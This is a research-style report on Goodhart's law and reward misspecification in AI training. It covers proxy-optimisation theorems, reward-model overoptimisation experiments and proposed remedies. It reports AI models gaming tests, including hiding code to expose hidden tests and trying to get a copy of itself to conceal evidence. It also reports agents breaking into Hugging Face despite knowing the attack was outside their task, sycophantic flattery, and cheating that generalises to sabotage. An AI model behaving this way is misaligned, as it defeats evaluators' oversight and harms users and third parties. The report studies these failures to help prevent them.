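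The main point comes from law rather than economics. Suppose a worker agrees to carry boxes across a room for a fixed sum per box, and someone later puts a vase in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around it because breaking it might mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed. Law and custom have in effect added a term to the contract. A robot rewarded only for each box it carries has no reason to avoid the vase.

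A rule against breaking vases would not solve the problem, because people would forgive a broken vase if the boxes held urgent medical supplies. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want systems that can predict what a community would condemn and count its disapproval against an action. They offer this as a conjecture and a research programme, and give no method for building such a system. A prediction of disapproval would also be a proxy, and a system could learn to avoid being noticed instead of avoiding harm.

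### When the proxy leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when an incomplete reward does unlimited harm. In their model, a person's goal depends on several attributes of the world and rises with each of them. Once the limited resources are fully used, raising one attribute means lowering another. An AI system receives a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and ignores at least one. The system gradually changes the world until the proxy reaches its maximum or, if there is no maximum, keeps raising the proxy forever.

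If the system settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy ignores ends at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the system could reduce it and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

This need not be disastrous, because the lowest level may be tolerable. The main theorem gives conditions under which it is disastrous. Suppose that for every level of the goal, however low, the set of feasible states at least that good is bounded, meaning that going too far in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than that level. Then optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the goal down to any chosen level or below, provided that an ignored attribute can fall far enough. Conversely, if the set is unbounded for some level, a system can optimise at least one incomplete proxy without this guaranteed harm.

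Diminishing returns are enough to bound the set if two further conditions hold. Each attribute must contribute separately to the goal and to the use of resources, and the resources needed for one more unit of an attribute must never fall towards zero.

Suppose a video site cares about engagement, *a*, and its users' well-being, *b*. Its goal is (1 − 2⁻ᵃ) + (1 − 2⁻ᵇ), so each extra unit of either is worth half as much as the one before. Resources limit *a* + *b* to 4. The site starts with no engagement and well-being of 4, and tells a system to maximise engagement:

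| Engagement | Well-being | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 6 | −2 | −2.02 |
| 8 | −4 | −14.00 |
| 10 | −6 | −62.00 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first, then cancels the early gains, and then does damage that roughly doubles with each further unit of engagement. If well-being could not fall below 0, the system would stop in the third row, where the goal is no lower than at the start. If the goal were *a* + *b*, every trade would leave it at 4, so optimisation would do no harm.

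Unlimited harm therefore requires an attribute with no floor, or a very low one. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a recommendation system with four attributes, the squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100. The best total is 20, with 5 of each. A system that maximises the sum of only two attributes ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the others, for a total of 14.1, so the loss is limited to about 5.9.

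The model also assumes that attributes compete for resources once the system has used up any slack, so the theorem fits the English eye clinic better than the Indian bonus scheme.

They propose two remedies. The first requires the system to leave every ignored attribute unchanged, so that any gain on the proxy is a gain for the goal. If the video site began with no engagement and well-being of 2, the system could raise engagement to 2 and reach the best outcome. But from the starting point in the table it could do nothing, because all the resources are already in use. The larger difficulty is that the system would have to protect many things that nobody has listed.

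In the second remedy, a person regularly checks the state of the world and either gives the system a new proxy or switches it off. The new proxy should contain the attributes that currently add most to the goal for the resources they use. For the video site, the person would reward engagement until both attributes reach 2, and then stop. Improvement is guaranteed only if the system changes the world little between checks and never lowers an attribute outside the proxy without using the freed resources to raise the proxy. If the system might waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off at once. The system also must not interfere with the person's ability to change its objective.

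Combining the remedies works best in theory. The person lets the system trade the most valuable attribute against the least valuable one, holds everything else fixed, and repeats this until the world reaches the best attainable state. This requires much more knowledge than Neth's rule of stopping when outcomes get worse, because the person must know at each step how much every attribute matters, which is already most of a complete objective.

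A reward can also go wrong by including something it should not. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a reward that gives a little credit for a step on the way to the goal. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100 points but is followed by about a thousand steps that earn nothing. A system that keeps returning to the goal averages only about 0.1 points a step. If designers also give 5 points for each step spent at the halfway stage, the best policy is to stay there forever. The 100 points and the thousand steps are invented, but the theorem also uses a bonus one twentieth the size of the reward for reaching the goal. The theorem proves that a small mistake in the reward can have this effect, but because it covers only one constructed environment, it doesn't show that small mistakes usually do.

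### When the proxy is the goal plus an error

A reward model may cover everything people care about and still score some answers too highly. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang treat the measure as the goal plus an error and examine how selecting only the highest-scoring options affects the goal. For most of the paper, they assume the error is independent of the goal.

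If the score is the sum of the goal and an independent error, both normally distributed with an average of zero, the expected goal is the score multiplied by the goal's share of the total variance. With a variance of 1 for each, a score of 4 implies an expected goal of 2. This is Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional variant of Goodhart's law. A higher score exaggerates the gain but still implies a higher expected goal. The correlation between score and goal among the top scorers falls towards zero, though extremely slowly, because their scores become too close together to tell them apart.

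The result changes when large errors are more common. Suppose the goal is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the error follows an exponential distribution with an average of 0.1. Selection with a threshold of 1 raises the average goal from 0.5 to 0.90. Raising the threshold further selects only for larger errors, so the average goal stays at 0.90.

With a power-law error, the chance of an error above *x* falls only as a power of *x*, so enormous errors are rare but not negligible. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if the goal is bounded in the same way, and the error's density falls as *x* to the power −β with β above 3 (and not exactly 4, for technical reasons), the correlation among the top scorers becomes negative. Taking β = 5 and a minimum error of 0.1 gives these results:

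| Minimum score | Share of options that qualify | Average goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 1 in 30 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1 in 34,000 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.9 million | 0.57 |
| 20 | 1 in 1.4 billion | 0.52 |

Only a huge error can produce a score of 20, and an option with such an error could have almost any goal value. Extreme selection therefore loses the benefit of moderate selection, but it never makes the average goal value lower than random choice would. The decline begins only when there are very many options, so it would never appear when an employer chooses from 30 applicants, but it might when a training process compares billions of possibilities.

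El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, as a rough rule, that selecting fewer than the top 14% can be counterproductive even when the correlation between goal and measure is 0.99. The rule seems too cautious for the example in the table, where the correlation is 0.987. The cutoff under the rule would be the top 16%, but the top 3% do better on the goal, on average, than the top 16%.

When the goal can also take extreme values, the result depends on whether extreme goal values or extreme errors are more common. Suppose the goal's density falls as a power −γ and the error's as a power −β, with both exponents above 3. If γ is smaller than β, extreme scores mostly reflect extreme goal values, and the correlation between score and goal among top scorers approaches 1. If γ is larger, this correlation becomes negative according to the theorem, but the theorem's formula gives a negative value only if γ exceeds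 β by more than 1. With γ = 4.5 and β = 4, for example, the formula gives a small positive correlation. Among top scorers, higher scores therefore tend to go with lower goal values only if the error has a considerably heavier tail than the goal.

Results can be much worse if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance for every value of the goal, but extreme errors are more common for worse options. The highest scores then come increasingly from terrible options, and the expected value of the goal falls without limit. This might happen if harmful plans were also the hardest to evaluate.

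Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence between the goal and the error more generally. When both are normally distributed, dependence changes little. If the goal's variance is *A*, the error's is *B* and their covariance is *C*, the expected goal at a very high score is (*A* + *C*)/(*A* + *B* + 2*C*) times the score. With equal variances this fraction is one half, whatever the covariance. They assume that *A* is larger than *B*, which keeps the fraction positive. If the error varies more than the goal and tends to be high when the goal is low, the fraction can be negative, but then the measure was negatively correlated with the goal from the start.

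They also give an example with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large when the goal is close to zero, its minimum. As the required score rises, the expected goal falls to zero. It falls faster when extreme errors are rarer, because a very large error is then even stronger evidence of a very low goal. With a minimum error of 1 and a required score of 10, the expected goal is about 0.01 if β is 3 and about 0.001 if β is 4, which makes extreme errors rarer. This is one constructed case, but it shows that making extreme errors rarer does not always help.

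All these theorems describe selection from a fixed population of options. Training also changes which options a system produces, and a deployed system can change the people it serves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate this with a simulated recommendation system whose user comes to like whatever they have already watched. The measure underestimates how quickly this happens. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the version that did best on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best available version scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not claim that real recommendation systems behave like this.

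The main missing evidence is how often reward models make very large errors, and on which answers. Whether these theorems predict trouble depends on both. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for measurements of how common heavy tails are in real applications. Average accuracy would not provide this, because it is a poor measure of errors on the rare answers that intense optimisation finds.

### Over-optimisation in the laboratory

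Before these statistical results appeared, experiments had shown that optimising a proxy can first improve and then worsen performance on the true objective. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. As they optimised a language model against a smaller model's score, the large model's score first rose and then fell. Karwowski and colleagues (2023) found similar reversals in simpler problems, where they could also work out when to stop training.

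These experiments suggest that over-optimisation can be gradual enough to catch. But the researchers could see the true score throughout because they had chosen it themselves. Developers who train a system on real people's preferences have no such score, so they need an audit measure instead.

### How much a safe objective must specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable system for its objective to be safe. They consider rewards for outcomes, such as curing a disease, rather than for copying what a person would do. The designer fixes the reward before the system learns about its surroundings, and the system then finds the behaviour with the highest expected reward.

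One formal definition of catastrophe compares a system's performance with that of two uninformed systems. The first knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes, like an untrained robot that falls over and is useless but harmless. The second understands the world perfectly but pursues an arbitrary objective, and might rearrange everything in a way people would hate. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between those of the two systems.

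According to the theorem, a safe reward must contain at least *D*/*p* bits of information about the designer's preferences. Here *p* is the chance that a capable system could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. *D* depends on the threshold and on how badly an arbitrary objective performs, and grows as safe outcomes become rarer. *D* is divided by *p* because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible. If only one outcome in a thousand is attainable, the designer must in effect identify about a thousand safe ones to have a good chance that the system can reach one of them.

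The minimum varies enormously with these inputs. Rewards run from −1 to 1. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary objective achieves about 0.001 (strictly, its average plus half a standard deviation). Then *D* is about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a million, a safe reward needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. A person's choice between two answers provides at most one bit, so this would take at least 4 million comparisons, which is expensive but possible. If *p* is one in a trillion, the minimum is about 500 gigabytes.

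Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be too large to be practical. They suggest that describing one future of a company's software might take terabytes, and that a designer might need millions or billions of such descriptions. For *D* to be that large, safe outcomes would have to be vastly rarer than in the example above. The theorem shows what the requirement depends on but does not prove that it cannot be met.

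It also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. A system that learned that flooding one town was bad could not infer that flooding the next would be bad too. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which a system can generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between them. They argue that *p* would stay tiny because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. This seems doubtful for broad groups. If one group contained every future in which the power grid runs normally, a capable system could nearly always bring about at least one of those futures.

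The paper's worked example is more persuasive than its estimate. A coding agent maintains the software for a power grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The paper compares this with a 2026 study by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini on AI agents that modify software tests to improve their scores. A designer could forbid each trick after discovering it, but might not be able to list them all beforehand. The 2026 evidence confirms that agents exploit tests, but not that the results get worse as agents become more capable.

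A more hopeful theorem concerns a system with a penalty that keeps it close to the best uninformed behaviour and a parameter, λ, that sets the weight of the reward relative to that penalty. However few bits the designer can provide, some combination of reward and λ makes the system do better than an uninformed one, as long as some of the best uninformed behaviours turn out better than others. Marklund and colleagues call this "Goldilocks' Law". It resembles Baker's result that a distorted measure can be worth rewarding at a low enough rate. The theorem does not show how to find the right λ or how large the benefit would be.

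Such penalties can also fail. According to Majka and El-Mhamdi, work in 2024 proved that if rewards have a heavy tail, some behaviour will earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward at a low penalty while achieving little of the goal. The two results are compatible because Goldilocks' Law assumes finitely many behaviours and outcomes, and lets the designer choose both the reward and λ.

Both this model and the omitted-attributes theorem assume a system that fully optimises its objective. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) starts from the premise that training never produces such a system. A model can represent only some behaviours, learns from a limited sample of situations, and stops training before finding the best settings. It would fully optimise its objective only if all of these errors were zero, which never happens in practice.

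This weakens the theorems as predictions about existing systems, and developers sometimes stop training early for that reason. Marklund and colleagues likewise leave open whether a trained system behaves as if it were maximising anything. Maier and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that an imperfectly trained system has learned something slightly different from its stated objective, so even a perfect objective would leave a gap between what developers want and what the system does. Under strong optimisation, they argue, this gap will plausibly make the system act against its developers' intentions by default, because the conditions for a better result are narrow and nobody can identify in advance the point at which results turn bad.

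The theorems that predict severe harm from optimising a proxy rely on specific conditions, such as an attribute that the proxy ignores and that can fall without limit, or errors that favour the worst options. They therefore do not show that severe harm happens by default. When the proxy's errors are normally distributed, more optimisation keeps improving the true goal. When the goal is bounded and the errors are independent and heavy-tailed, more optimisation loses the earlier gains but does no worse than choosing at random. Nobody has yet measured how often the training of real systems meets the conditions for severe harm.

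## What the cases suggest for designing AI objectives

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this behaviour to a combination of changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The ratings were useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Its account does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

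Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, so it relied on the favourable results and released the update, then began withdrawing it three days later.

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, found that cheating can make a model almost impossible to measure. It estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. In June 2026 METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.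 On one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the tests it was supposed to pass blind. The estimate therefore depends on how METR scores the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

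METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The first may be too low, because the model might have solved some of the tasks if it had not cheated, and the last gives it credit for work it did not do.

OpenAI's audits of two popular coding benchmarks found faults in both. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from public software projects, and a model passes a task if its code passes tests it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 tasks that one of its models often failed, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests rejected correct code because it lacked a function name that wasn't in the instructions. If nobody could pass those 82 tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could also reproduce details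 of some tasks or their solutions from memory.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, and the best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the new test's tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Only the copying and memorising resemble the gaming in the human cases. The faulty tasks were poor measures from the start, like the original assumption about plug-in hybrids.

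### What a model learns along with the cheat

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published experiments on what else a model learns when training rewards cheating. Jose and Stastny (2026) report in *Shallow Beliefs* that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety research.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3, an openly available model. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and told it about ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test ran. Models that learned to cheat then behaved worse in unrelated situations, while models that never learned to cheat did not. In one of these situations, a model working as a trading assistant could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking financial rules.

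The researchers prevented most of the harm by adding an instruction during training that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still cheated, but its other behaviour stayed close to that of models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny think that models already associate cheating with other misconduct, and that the instruction breaks the association. But another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from such instructions. The training included hints about how to cheat, so these results don't show how often ordinary training has the same effect.

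### Optimise less hard when much is unmeasured

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield adopted Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to weaken rewards. An AI developer can do this by stopping training earlier or by penalising a model more heavily for moving away from its original behaviour.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) show why stopping earlier might help. They trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, using a second AI model as a judge. For each question, the judge had a rubric, a list of criteria such as "uses clear language", and the reward depended on how many criteria it marked as met. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much to run also graded the model's answers to questions from a separate test.

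On medical questions, both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then fell to about 28% by step 600, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. Most of the later training therefore lowered the stronger judge's score while raising the training judge's score, which set the reward.

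Some evidence also comes from released models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of AI testing, cites a comparison of DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a version with additional reinforcement learning (training on rewards). DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in a set of tool-use tasks 0.6% of the time, and R1-Zero did so 13.9% of the time. The survey calls this suggestive, and one pair of models can't establish a general rule.

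Stopping training too soon also gives up real improvement. The best stopping point differed between the medical and scientific questions, and Yang and colleagues could find it only because they had a better judge than the one they trained against. In the human cases, too, how easy the measure was to game explained more of the difference between good and bad results than how strong the incentive was.

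### Keep audit measures out of training

The cases suggest that a measure works better as a check when nobody is rewarded for scoring well on it. NAEP could reveal inflated scores in Texas because no school gained by preparing for it. Wells Fargo's staff began faking deposits once managers rewarded the share of accounts with money in them. Applying this to AI is an inference, but developers have adopted similar practices for their own reasons. Yang and colleagues used their stronger judge only for checking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the training judge's verdicts with the unanimous verdicts of three models from different developers, which should reduce the influence of any one judge's quirks.

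Another possible audit measure is the chain of thought, the text a model generates while working towards an answer. It sometimes reveals a plan to cheat. If developers penalise such text in training, the model may learn to leave out the plan and cheat anyway. METR therefore praised OpenAI for not training GPT-5.6 Sol against its chain of thought, and was somewhat reassured that the model's misconduct was easy to see.

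METR added that it might worry more if future models showed much less misconduct, because they might have learned to hide it. OpenAI had already told METR of attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. This makes later good results hard to interpret. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports tests by the security company Gray Swan in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated only 0.8% of the time. That could reflect better training or better concealment, and the rate alone cannot distinguish them. (OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

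Keeping a measure out of the reward does not fully protect it. A developer who trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one with the best audit score has selected on that score, and repeated selection can eventually favour versions that do well on the audit without being better. An automated judge may also miss the same errors as the judge it is checking. Audits also help only if someone acts on the results, and OpenAI failed to act on its testers' doubts about GPT-4o.

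### Revise the objective as failures appear

European regulators replaced the old laboratory test cycle for cars when it proved unreliable, and added a road test for NOx. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell similarly recommend that a person regularly update an AI system's proxy objective. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) argue that fixing a reward model tends to produce new gaming of whatever it still omits, and they compare this to how banks respond to new financial rules.

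Revision has had mixed results so far. OpenAI added checks for flattery after the GPT-4o update, which makes that mistake less likely, but its replacement for SWE-bench Verified turned out to have similar faults. Revision also deals only with failures that someone has noticed, and by then the model may have learned habits that a better reward does not remove.

Wang and Huang propose predicting failures in advance. Their method compares how much the reward model values each quality of an answer with how much the developer values it. The distortion index for a quality is

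λ(r/w) + (1 − λ)

where r is its weight in the reward, w is its weight in the developer's goal, and λ is the extent to which the reward, and not the goal, governs the model's behaviour. Suppose a developer gives accuracy a weight of 3 and pleasantness a weight of 1, but the reward model gives each a weight of 2. If λ is one half, the index is 0.83 for accuracy, 1.5 for pleasantness and 0.5 for anything the reward omits. The developer should then expect too much flattery, too little accuracy, and even greater neglect of the omitted qualities. (The weights are invented.)

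The approach has some promise because developers can examine how a reward model responds to different answers, while employers cannot examine a manager's private opinions in the same way. But it requires a list of the qualities that matter, and a developer who left flattery off the list would get no warning about it.

### Vary or conceal the tests

Yang and colleagues randomly removed some of the criteria from the reward at each training step and used the full list only for evaluation. This made the reward less predictable, much like Bentham's examinations. They took the idea from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training, so the comparison with examinations is this report's inference.

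Randomly removing criteria reduced the damage but did not prevent it. On scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46%, without removal. It fell 16.4 points, to about 53%, when about half of the criteria were missing at each step. Stopping the training without removal at its peak of 67.5% would have given a better result than either, but a developer without a stronger judge would not know when to stop.

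Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria all reward a tidy summary and each has a one-half chance of removal, all three are removed only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues improved the results by grouping similar criteria and removing each group as a unit.

Ederer, Holden and Meyer's agents spread their effort because they dislike risk. Risk aversion plays no part in training, so the improvement there probably has a different cause. Yang and colleagues suggest, though only as an intuition, that randomly removing criteria discourages shortcuts by making the reward noisier for answers that depend heavily on one criterion. As in the economic model, random selection cannot reward a quality that none of the criteria covers.

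The other option is to hide the tests. After finding that models remembered public coding tasks, OpenAI called for more tests that experts write privately. Private tests cost more, and outsiders can't easily check them for the kinds of faults that OpenAI found in public ones. A capable model may also find the hidden tests, which can give it a new way to exploit the evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, tried to expose METR's hidden tests.

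### Narrow the task

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggested that employers put easily measured tasks in separate jobs from the rest. A developer could similarly restrict an AI system to one field or a few tools. Wang and Huang's model gives a reason to do so, although the comparison with dividing up jobs is an inference.

Wang and Huang assume that every tool a system can use adds something to check, and that many pairs of tools do too, because the system can combine them badly. Suppose every pair needs checking and a developer can run three checks per tool. With 5 tools there are 15 things to check (5 tools and 10 pairs), and the developer can check them all. With 20 tools there are 210, and the developer can check 60, or 29%. With 50 there are 1,275, and the share falls to 12%. Wang and Huang prove that this share falls towards zero as tools are added unless spending on checks grows at least as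 fast as the square of the number of tools.

The theorem counts every unchecked combination equally, but most may be harmless, and a developer can check the most dangerous ones first. It also compares the system with an ideal one. A system with 50 tools and incomplete checks may still do more good than one with 5, just as England's incomplete hospital targets did more good than Scotland's looser ones. Narrowing a task also makes the system less useful to the many users who want it to write code, test it and explain it to a colleague.

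### Train the agent to value what the measure omits

Chaigneau and Sahuguet's remedy for a badly measured goal was a manager who already cared about it. The AI counterpart is to teach a model to care about honesty, safety and other qualities that its reward measures badly. Applying their result to AI is an inference, but it agrees with Wang and Huang's formula, in which the distortion shrinks as λ falls and the model follows the developer's goal more closely.

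Jose and Stastny tested whether beliefs taught to a model can control what it later learns from rewards. They trained Llama on about 56,000 artificial documents that described cheating as a useful way to find and fix flaws in tests. When they had given the model an instruction during training, it had learned to cheat without becoming worse in other ways, and they hoped the documents would have the same effect.

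At first the method seemed to have worked. The model expressed the new view when asked directly, in debates and under hostile prompts, and it judged its own cheating more favourably. But after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents, with misconduct scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across repeated runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models. In a separate experiment, documents that linked cheating with particular ethical views did make those views appear after training. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create a new association more reliably than they can override an old one.

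This tests the idea only indirectly, because the model learned a view of cheating from the documents, not concern for the qualities that a reward leaves out. Still, it exposes a serious weakness, since a developer can usually judge what a model values only from its answers, and here the answers were misleading.

### Acemoglu's case for narrower systems

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) would rather narrow the task than rely on a general system's values. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, he attributes recent security breaches to what he calls distorted intelligence. Developers train a general model on one specialised task after another, such as coding or legal work, using imperfect metrics for each. Every round changes the whole model, so a habit that raises the score in one field may cause trouble in another.

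Acemoglu's main example is a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents wrote in their logs that the attack was outside their task, but justified it with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". He compares such systems to a car with an impressive engine and faulty brakes. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026), The Korea Times' printing of the same article, he proposes simpler metrics, which he thinks are harder to game, and above all models that do clearly defined work in one field. He calls his diagnosis a suspicion, because models are too complex and opaque for anyone to be sure.

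The Anthropic experiments and Jose and Stastny's replication support part of the diagnosis, because models that learned to cheat at coding also behaved differently elsewhere. They give less support to using simpler metrics. Whether code passes a test is about as simple as a metric can be, and the models cheated on it. A Soviet target in tonnes was simple too, while the Indian teachers' tests were hard to game partly because they required understanding. OpenAI says more comprehensive reward signals produce better models, but its experience with user ratings shows that an additional signal can do harm.

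In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, another economist, Gans (2026), objects that confining AI to safe fields would discourage experimentation and leave it to a few organisations. He is optimistic that people can manage AI's distortions after they appear, because they have learned to manage each other's.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example of the robot and the vase suggests a more direct argument for general systems. A system that has learned from a wide range of human writing might recognise that it should walk around the vase, particularly if its training rewards people's overall judgement of what it did and not just the number of boxes it moves. A legal assistant trained only on legal metrics could learn to write confident advice that its graders like but that loses the client's case. To notice the problem, it would need to understand what the client wanted. The GPT-4o update also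 gives some support to broad judgement, because testers noticed from their general impression what the specific tests had missed.

But the users who clicked thumbs-up also gave a broad judgement, and they rewarded flattery. The argument works best when the judges have the expertise and time to examine the work and are hard to flatter. Their judgements are expensive, so developers still need reward models to imitate them.

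Developers may not have to choose between a general model and separate models for each field. Acemoglu accepts that applications using only some of a general model's abilities are more realistic than separate models. A legal assistant could use a general model's understanding but have access only to legal databases and a word processor. This would not stop it from giving bad legal advice, but it would make it much harder for the assistant to break into another company's systems.

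### Where people are a poor guide to AI

Gans's optimism depends on AI systems being enough like people for the same kinds of management to work. The economic models are based on the same assumption, and it fails in several ways.

A bonus changes what a courier does, but Baker's model assumes that it doesn't change the courier's preferences. Training changes the AI system itself, so what the system learned can persist after the reward is gone. The difference is one of degree, since the managers in Choi and colleagues' study also kept favouring a measure after the incentive for it ended. But AI developers can undo the change by restoring an earlier version of the system, which employers can't do with workers. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o in about 24 hours.

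People and AI systems also face different limits on effort. Baker's courier gets tired, which limits both the useful work and the gaming that a bonus can produce. An AI system's tasks can still compete for limited computing time, but fatigue does not limit its gaming. The system also may not fear being caught the way a Soviet manager who reported made-up output might. A low reward in training makes an action less likely, but the system does not necessarily experience it as a punishment or expect worse to follow.

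In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents to test how agents respond to other agents' cheating. When agents saw that a teammate's cheat had succeeded, 94% cheated too. Most also copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned a cheat down. This suggests that exposing a cheat can spread it, although managers who publicise a dismissal usually hope to deter cheating. A rejection label is a much milder deterrent than dismissal or prison, so the experiments don't fully test whether punishment could work.

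Training can also find exploits much faster than people can. Carmakers took more than a decade to find all the weaknesses in the old emissions test, while the stronger judge's scores in Yang and colleagues' experiments began to fall within about 240 training steps. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026) argues that AI systems adapt directly to their evaluations, while people are less single-minded and often ignore obvious ways to raise their scores. This is accurate when the evaluation supplies the training reward. But an ordinary test does not change the model that takes it, and its results affect later versions only if developers use them, so developers have some control over how quickly a test loses its value.

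Professional norms may be the most important difference. Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed fee works only because the builder is willing to take care without extra pay. Most Chicago teachers probably did not cheat seriously, although they had the opportunity. In Vaid's experiments, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else do it. The two settings are not directly comparable, but a developer can't assume that an AI system will have a conscientious teacher's restraint.

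Some AI systems seem to cheat less than others. In Gray Swan's tests, the cheating rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself and controls the conclusions. The tests cover only 25 scenarios, and a low rate may partly reflect concealed cheating. But differences this large suggest that training on rewards does not inevitably lead to frequent cheating.

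AI systems are also much easier to experiment on than the Soviet economy, which nobody could rerun with a different bonus formula. Jose and Stastny could train the same model several times with and without one instruction, and compare the results.
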